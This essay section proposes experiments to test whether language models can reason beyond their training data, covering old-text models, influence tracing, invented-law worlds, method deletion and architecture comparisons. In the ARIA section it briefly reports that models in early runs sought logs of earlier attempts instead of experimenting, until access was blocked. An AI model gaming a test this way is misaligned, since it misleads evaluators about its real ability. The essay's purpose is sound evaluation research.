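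According to Aaronson, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate by 20 November, while several results without one had been withdrawn. Wood warns that in many cases AI will be able to convince people that it has a proof more easily than it can find a correct one. A Lean proof doesn't remove that danger for the written proof it accompanies. Torres cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof.

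Some mathematical work, such as writing a clear explanation, can't be checked automatically either, and models have been less consistent at it. McBurnett reports that Tao calls AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed" because AI tends to dwell on trivial steps and rush through the interesting ones. Alpöge held back a 250,000-page written version of the Riemann proof because he considered it "slop". One would expect this if the limits come from training.

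Models seem to do better at finding errors in ordinary mathematical writing. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Readers using AI models reported problems within hours. About ninety people and their coding agents then translated the manuscript into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis. The models were useful before anyone had a formal version, but Lean was needed to settle whether the proof was valid.

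The successes in mathematics therefore make similar successes likely wherever software can easily test an answer. They are weaker evidence about history, medicine or management, where a wrong answer may look right for years. Questions in those fields are also seldom as exact as the Riemann hypothesis, which has had a precise statement since 1859. Gowers guesses in the *Remarks* that AI will soon also be good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. None of the six results tested this, because people chose the question each time.

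## Experiments that could decide the question

Outsiders don't know what the models that solved the open problems were trained on, so they can't tell how far the solutions went beyond the training data. An experiment that decides between the views needs a training set whose contents researchers know, or at least one that certainly leaves out some kind of knowledge. It also has to separate novelty from difficulty. Apple's largest puzzles, for example, were probably rarer in training texts than the small ones, but they also required much longer solutions, and either difference could explain the failures.

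People should attempt the same problems as the models, because a model's failure on a problem nobody can solve is little evidence of a limit specific to language models. Researchers should also publish in advance what result they expect and what would change their minds, because once a model has failed a problem, it is easy to find some way in which the problem was unfamiliar.

### A gap of 20 points

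Suppose researchers collect 200 problems of a kind that is common in a model's training data and 200 of a kind that is absent from it, and choose them so that people find both equally hard. The model solves 80% of the familiar problems and 60% of the unfamiliar ones. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.8 × 0.2/200 + 0.6 × 0.4/200) ≈ 0.045,

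or about 4.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to 29 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

This calculation assumes that the problems are independent. If the researchers generated each set from ten templates, with 20 problems per template, a model that solves one problem will often solve others from the same template. With a correlation of 0.3 between problems from the same template, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 2.6, to almost 12 points. A gap of 20 points could then easily be due to which templates the researchers happened to pick.

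If the gap is real, the model does worse on the unfamiliar kind for some reason other than what makes problems hard for people. The model can still solve problems of that kind, since it solved 120 of the 200. The gap alone wouldn't identify which of the three limits is responsible. If each problem takes ten steps, success rates of 97.8% and 95.0% per step would produce the two scores, so the model may be using the same procedure on both kinds, slightly less reliably on the unfamiliar one.

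The weak point of this experiment is matching the difficulty of the familiar and unfamiliar problems. If the human test-takers learned the familiar kind at school and score equally well on both, the unfamiliar problems are inherently easier, and the gap between the model's scores on the two kinds understates the effect of novelty. It would be better to recruit people who have practised neither kind.

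The gap becomes more informative when researchers repeat the test on the next generation of models. If the scores rise to 90% and 85%, the gap shrinks by 15 points, with a standard error of about 5.6. This would be fairly good evidence that the limit has moved. To tell whether it moved because developers trained on the unfamiliar kind of problem, researchers would need to know the training data or test a third kind that nobody has seen.

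### Models that have read only old texts

Demis Hassabis proposed a much more ambitious test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. As The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports, he would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence. The cutoff limits what the model can have read, and physicists can check its answer against the known theory.

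Experimenters could also ask the model to calculate how far the Sun's gravity deflects passing starlight. Einstein's 1911 calculation gave 0.83 arcseconds, and his finished theory of 1915 gave about 1.7, twice as much. A model that derives the larger value has gone beyond Einstein's work up to 1911, whereas one that gives the smaller value may only be repeating his 1911 paper.

A 1911 cutoff would leave one of the most important premises of general relativity in the training data, because Einstein had published the equivalence principle in 1907. This is the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models can't find such premises. He accepts that models are good at induction, which infers a rule from many cases, and increasingly good at deduction, which applies a rule to a case. But he thinks they are "structurally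 incapable" of abduction, the invention of an explanation when data are scarce. A 1906 cutoff would test his claim better, and researchers could then add the equivalence principle to the prompt to see how much it helps.

Science and Technology Daily's Chinese-language report *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), which draws on a feature in *Nature*, describes a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it observations available to physicists at the time, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the elevator thought experiment that later led Einstein to general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics texts without connecting the phenomena.

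We can learn little about transformers from this, because the models are so weak. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compared several historical models, including their own TypewriterLM and GPT-1900, which comes from Hla's public code repository. The science questions below are from the harder part of a grade-school test. Most have four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

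| Model | Text up to | Weights | Science questions | Earlier events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 23.9% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 27.9% | 6.2% |
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 51.6% | not tested |

The last column gives the share of historical events from before each model's cutoff that a version tuned for conversation could describe and date correctly. A model that does no better than guessing on grade-school science, and can describe and date only one event in 18, would fail to discover general relativity whatever its architecture.

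The language of the test accounts for some of TypewriterLM's weakness. On a test of everyday common sense, GPT-2 XL, a small modern model, scored 12 points higher than TypewriterLM. When Luo and colleagues rewrote suitable questions in 1800s prose, the gap shrank to about one point.

### Why old text is a poor training set

The more serious problem is the shortage of text. TypewriterLM's training data contained 54 billion tokens, compared with about 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3, whose design it follows. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists 80 billion tokens for Ranke-4B, another family of historical models, and provides 3.1 billion words of Polish. The large collections are mostly in English, but Einstein wrote his papers in German, and the geometry he needed was mostly in German, French and Italian. Only one source in TypewriterLM's collection consists entirely of scientific papers, and it supplies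 0.13% of the tokens.

The text is also full of scanning errors. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts with the same computing power. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. They estimate they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far weaker than the models that solved the open problems.

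Text written after a model's cutoff date is hard to keep out of its training data. The 1930 model, talkie, has information about Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced one leak in TypewriterLM to journals that a library had catalogued under the year of their first issue. A journal founded before 1913 could therefore bring in everything it printed afterwards, which is how information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 got into the model.

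On the strictest measure, TypewriterLM's tuned version recalled about one of 1,168 later events. But it recalled only 6.2% of the events it was supposed to know. If it recalls leaked events equally rarely, that one answer corresponds to about 16 leaked events. A weak model can appear free of leaks because it recalls little of its training data, and the leaks may become visible only as models improve.

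Leaks can also enter without modern documents. *SciTBERT* (2026) points out that a tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, carries information about the texts it was built from. If it has a single token for "spacetime", for example, this gives the model a hint that the word matters. Luo and colleagues therefore built their tokeniser from old text. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) shows that the date limit must apply to later training as well as pretraining. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers during reinforcement learning, and after this training an earlier version of talkie answered in numbered lists, like a modern website.

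General relativity is also a bad first target because thousands of physicists had access to the evidence in 1911 and hardly any of them got near the theory. A model could fail the test and still be as good as nearly all of them. Testing models on hundreds of later discoveries of varying difficulty would be more useful, especially if many of them were made by several people independently. In 1936, for instance, Emil Post arrived at much the same model of computation as Alan Turing, which suggests that a good logician could have found the idea.

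Levine and colleagues have run one modest test of this kind, on whether a model trained on text from before digital computers could learn to program. They showed it a few examples in Python and gave it 100 attempts at each new problem. It did far worse than a modern model, though it slowly improved with scale. All its correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best case, it saw a function that shifts each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and wrote the reverse function by changing a plus to a minus. This is a real but very small success on something its training data can't have contained, and it fits any of the views.

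### Tracing an answer to its sources

Instead of limiting what a model reads, researchers can try to find out which documents it used. For a document d and an answer a, a common estimate is

influence(d, a) ≈ g(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d).

Here g(d) lists how the model's error on the document would change with a small increase in each weight, and g(a) does the same for the answer. H describes how these slopes change with the weights, and dividing by it turns the slope into a step of suitable size. Roughly, the influence is positive if adjusting the weights to fit the document would also make the answer more likely.

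In 2024, Laura Ruis and colleagues used such estimates in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They studied models with 7 and 35 billion weights and 2.5 billion tokens sampled from their training data. The most influential documents often contained the answers to factual questions, but usually not to simple mathematics questions. A document that helped with one mathematics question tended to help with others of the same type, and many of these documents demonstrated a method in a formula or code. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) describes other tracing work with a similar contrast between memorisation-like support for knowledge and generalisation-like support for reasoning.

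This counts against the idea that models retrieve whole solutions, but it is compatible with Kambhampati's looser version, in which they retrieve methods. The questions were also easy ones, such as finding the slope of a line, with many worked examples on the web. Problems that need a rarely described method are more interesting, but tracing works worst on them. As *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* notes, it is hard to attribute an ability to documents when the model's accuracy is close to chance.

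Outsiders can do this work on models such as Olmo, whose developer, the research institute Ai2, publishes the training data. Ai2 also has a tool that finds word-for-word matches between an answer and those data. A match is strong evidence of copying, but the lack of one proves little, since the data may contain the same idea in other words.

To confirm an estimate of which documents influenced a model, researchers have to remove those documents and retrain it. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, this took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or a week on 32 GPUs. A similar test would be worth running for reasoning. If an Olmo model solves a new problem but a version retrained without the ten most influential documents can't, the original was probably adapting a particular solution. If the retrained version fails only when 10,000 documents from several fields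 are removed, the original had learned something more general.

### Worlds with invented laws

No existing document can state the laws of a newly invented world. ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research, built five such worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each has around five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth. A program called Albert gives a language model simulated instruments and up to 24 hours to propose hypotheses, choose experiments and interpret the results.

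ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) reports very uneven results. GPT-5.5 found all five rules in chemistry, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two. Gemini found every rule in the causal world, where GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics, and some rules were not found by any model. But scores had risen a lot in the six months before the test, and both models now have successors.

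ARIA wanted to test the argument that a model trained on a distribution of texts can discover only simple derivations of rules it has already seen. The result in chemistry seems to count against this, if the rules were unlike known ones. ARIA keeps the rules secret to keep them out of training data, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking them. It also warns that if language models help to create worlds with such rules, the worlds may suit language models.

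The scoring is generous because ARIA ran each model three times per world, counted the best run and did not penalise false rules. A model with an independent 50% chance of finding each of five rules would find 2.5 per run on average, but its best run out of three would average 3.4. In some early runs, the models looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing experiments, until ARIA blocked their access. No people tried the same worlds, so nobody knows whether three rules out of five is a poor result.

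A better score would count the experiments a solver needs to find the hidden rule. If a program picks the rule at random from 2^20 (about a million) candidates, and each experiment has a yes-or-no result, no method can guarantee finding it in fewer than 20 experiments, because no experiment is guaranteed to eliminate more than half of the remaining candidates. A solver that needs 25 is reasoning very efficiently, and one that needs 5,000 is mostly guessing. The same measure works for people and is close to Chollet's idea of learning efficiency. The designer can also vary the number of candidates without changing how familiar the rules look, which separates difficulty from novelty.

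Another experiment used a real law but a fully controlled training set. According to Science and Technology Daily, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues trained a model of orbital mechanics on many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, hoping it would arrive at the law of gravity. Instead, it produced a different, wrong law for each system. This shows well that a model can learn something useful about data without finding the simple rule behind them. But the model was specialised, and nothing obvious in its task favoured a single law over several that worked locally. Albert's models have to state their rules in words, which favours general rules more strongly.

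### Deleting a method

Developers could test whether a model can reinvent a method by removing just that method from a modern training set, which would avoid the shortage of old text. The 2016 polynomial argument that Gowers gives as his example of a surprising new method would be a good candidate. Developers would delete every document that describes or uses it, train a model on everything else, and ask the model for a better bound in the cap-set problem. Thousands of mathematicians missed the argument before 2016, so the test would allow a rough comparison with humans.

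Researchers would need to train a second model in the same way on the complete data, to show that the problem isn't simply too hard. After the first model has tried without help, they should also explain the method to it in its prompt. Different combinations of results would have different explanations.

| Complete data | Method deleted | Method deleted, then explained | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
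| Solves | Solves | Solves | The model reinvented the method, or some descriptions remained |
| Solves | Fails | Solves | It can use the method but did not find it |
| Solves | Fails | Fails | It needs more examples before it can use the method |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The problem is too hard for this model |

Zahavy and Graepel would expect the result in the second row. It would be fairly strong evidence for their view if it held across many methods and large numbers of attempts, and if models kept failing after more reinforcement learning on other problems.

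The deletion would never be perfect. If 100,000 documents mention a method and a filter finds 99.9% of them, 100 remain. Those may be enough for a model to learn the method, since in the experiments with strings of letters a tiny share of the missing examples quickly restored accuracy. Developers can test this by training more models with 10, 100 and 1,000 documents put back. If accuracy rises sharply between 10 and 100 documents, they can't trust a filter that may leave 100 behind.

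Making a finished model forget the method, which researchers call unlearning, would take much less compute. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* gives two reasons to distrust the results. Suppressed knowledge can come back when a model learns unrelated facts, so what looks like reinvention may be recovered knowledge. Unlearning can also damage knowledge of related subjects, so a failure to reinvent the method may be a side effect of that damage.

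Nobody appears to have published an experiment that deletes a whole method of reasoning from a model's training data, but linguists have done this with a grammatical construction. Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald trained small transformers on text without any phrases like "a beautiful five days", which unusually put "a" before a plural. The models still learned to prefer the construction to scrambled versions, apparently by generalising from related phrases such as "a few days". This gives some support to the view that models can go beyond their data. However, a construction that resembles many other phrases in the text is much easier to learn than a new idea in mathematics, and researchers who delete a method of reasoning will have to decide how many similar methods to delete as well.

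### Changing the architecture

To find out whether the transformer architecture causes a failure, researchers have to train a different kind of model on the same data, with the same computing power, and see whether it does better. None of the experiments above can show this. This comparison is the most important test of the narrowness claim, because the claim is about a particular architecture.

The talkie project offers the reverse comparison. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie with the same architecture and amount of computing, but on text from the web. The twin, which is available from talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page, does better than talkie on average. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halves the difference, and the two models perform similarly on basic language and numeracy. Because the architecture is identical, the remaining difference must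 come from the data.

In 2024, Roger Waleffe and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, trained transformers and Mamba models with 8 billion weights on the same data of up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Mamba compresses the earlier text into a state of fixed size instead of using every earlier token directly. The pure Mamba models matched or beat the transformers on many tasks but did worse where they had to copy text or learn from examples in the prompt. A hybrid of Mamba and a few attention layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks. This is only weak evidence for the narrowness claim, because the hybrid still relies on attention and standard tasks aren't designed to be unfamiliar.

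*Filtered Corpus Training* (2024), a study of grammar, comes closer to what is needed. It removed particular constructions from the training text, as Misra and Mahowald did, and compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The transformers were better at predicting text in general, but the two designs did about equally well on the missing constructions. If this held for reasoning, it would suggest that what models can do beyond their data depends less on the architecture than both critics and admirers of transformers assume.

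A proper experiment would give each architecture the 200 familiar and 200 unfamiliar problems and compare the gaps between their scores on the two sets, because one architecture may be better overall. If each gap has a standard error of 4.5 points and the errors are independent, the difference between the gaps has a standard error of 4.5 × √2 ≈ 6.4 points, so only a difference of more than about 12 points would be convincing. Using the same problems for both models should reduce the error, and larger tests would reduce it further.

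Equal conditions are hard to define. Training a transformer takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. A design that needs twice as many operations per weight and token can have only half as many weights if it is trained on the same number of tokens with the same amount of computation. Engineers have also spent nine years improving the training of transformers, so a new design may do worse because nobody has tuned it yet. The models should also be allowed the same amount of computation when they answer. Graepel's and LeCun's proposals add search or planning at that stage, so comparing them with a transformer that uses only a short chain of thought would be unfair.

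If several very different designs fail on the same unfamiliar problems, the cause is probably the data or the way developers train all of them. If only the transformer fails, its design is at fault, either because no setting of its weights could solve the problems or because the design makes such a setting hard to find in training. Merrill and Sabharwal expect any design as parallel as the transformer to share the limits of its single forward pass, so at least one of the other designs should process text step by step.

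### Who decides what is new

Unlike Hassabis's test, most tests of originality have no known answer, so somebody has to judge whether an idea is new. Developers often leave this to another language model, which is cheap but unreliable. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, published in October 2026, tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic as judges.

The researchers selected ideas from papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They took 154 from highly rated papers that reviewers had praised as novel, and 145 from rejected papers whose novelty reviewers had questioned. They also had a model generate 154 ideas, giving it only a research area and an instruction to be novel. An expert compared 30 pairs of human and generated ideas and preferred the human idea every time.

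In one experiment, changing a few words of the prompt shifted a judge's accuracy at picking the more novel of two ideas by more than 50 percentage points, so with one of the wordings the judge must have done worse than chance. Letting the judges search the literature or reason for longer did not consistently help. Two systems built to assess novelty did worse than Claude Opus 4.6 with a simple prompt.

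The labels are rough because reviewers can be wrong about originality, and the researchers assumed without checking that most of the generated ideas were less novel. But a judge that reverses its verdict because of a few words is unreliable whichever verdict is right. Models newer than the ones tested may do better.

Human judges also have trouble judging novelty. Wood complained about the unit distance proof, while Gowers praised it. Mullainathan calls the result a real conceptual advance because the model introduced new abstractions on a small scale, but he says it still combined ideas from the literature. These opinions differ mainly over how large a step must be to count as new.

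Researchers could avoid some of this by setting the standard beforehand. They could give specialists a proof without saying whether a person or a model wrote it, then ask them to name the closest earlier work and list the steps missing from that work. They should accept a correct solution that differs from the historical one, since a model that explains gravity in another way hasn't failed. For a few results, the best evidence will come later, from whether other people use the idea.

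### What each view predicts

The predictions below are for models that are strong enough for the test, which rules out today's historical models.

| Experiment | Confined | Limited by training | No limit that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar problems of equal difficulty | The gap persists from one generation to the next | The gap closes for kinds that developers train on and reappears for others | The gap closes even for kinds that nobody trained on |
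| Old texts only | Models find later results that adapt known methods, but no new premises | Success rises with more and cleaner text and with practice in related subjects | Strong models also find results that needed new concepts |
| Tracing answers to documents | Answers depend on a few documents with similar solutions | Answers depend on many examples of the same method and fail where these are rare | Answers combine methods from distant subjects, including rare ones |
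| Worlds with invented laws | Models find rules that resemble known ones and miss the rest | Scores rise after practice in similar worlds, but much less in other kinds | Scores approach those of the best people in new kinds of worlds without practice |
| A deleted method | Models can use the method once somebody explains it, but never reinvent it | Models reinvent it when related methods remain and training has rewarded exploration | Models reinvent it, or find something equally good, given enough attempts |
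| Different architectures, same data and computing power | Another design has a clearly smaller gap on unfamiliar problems | All designs have similar gaps, which change with the data | Gaps are small in every design that is strong enough |
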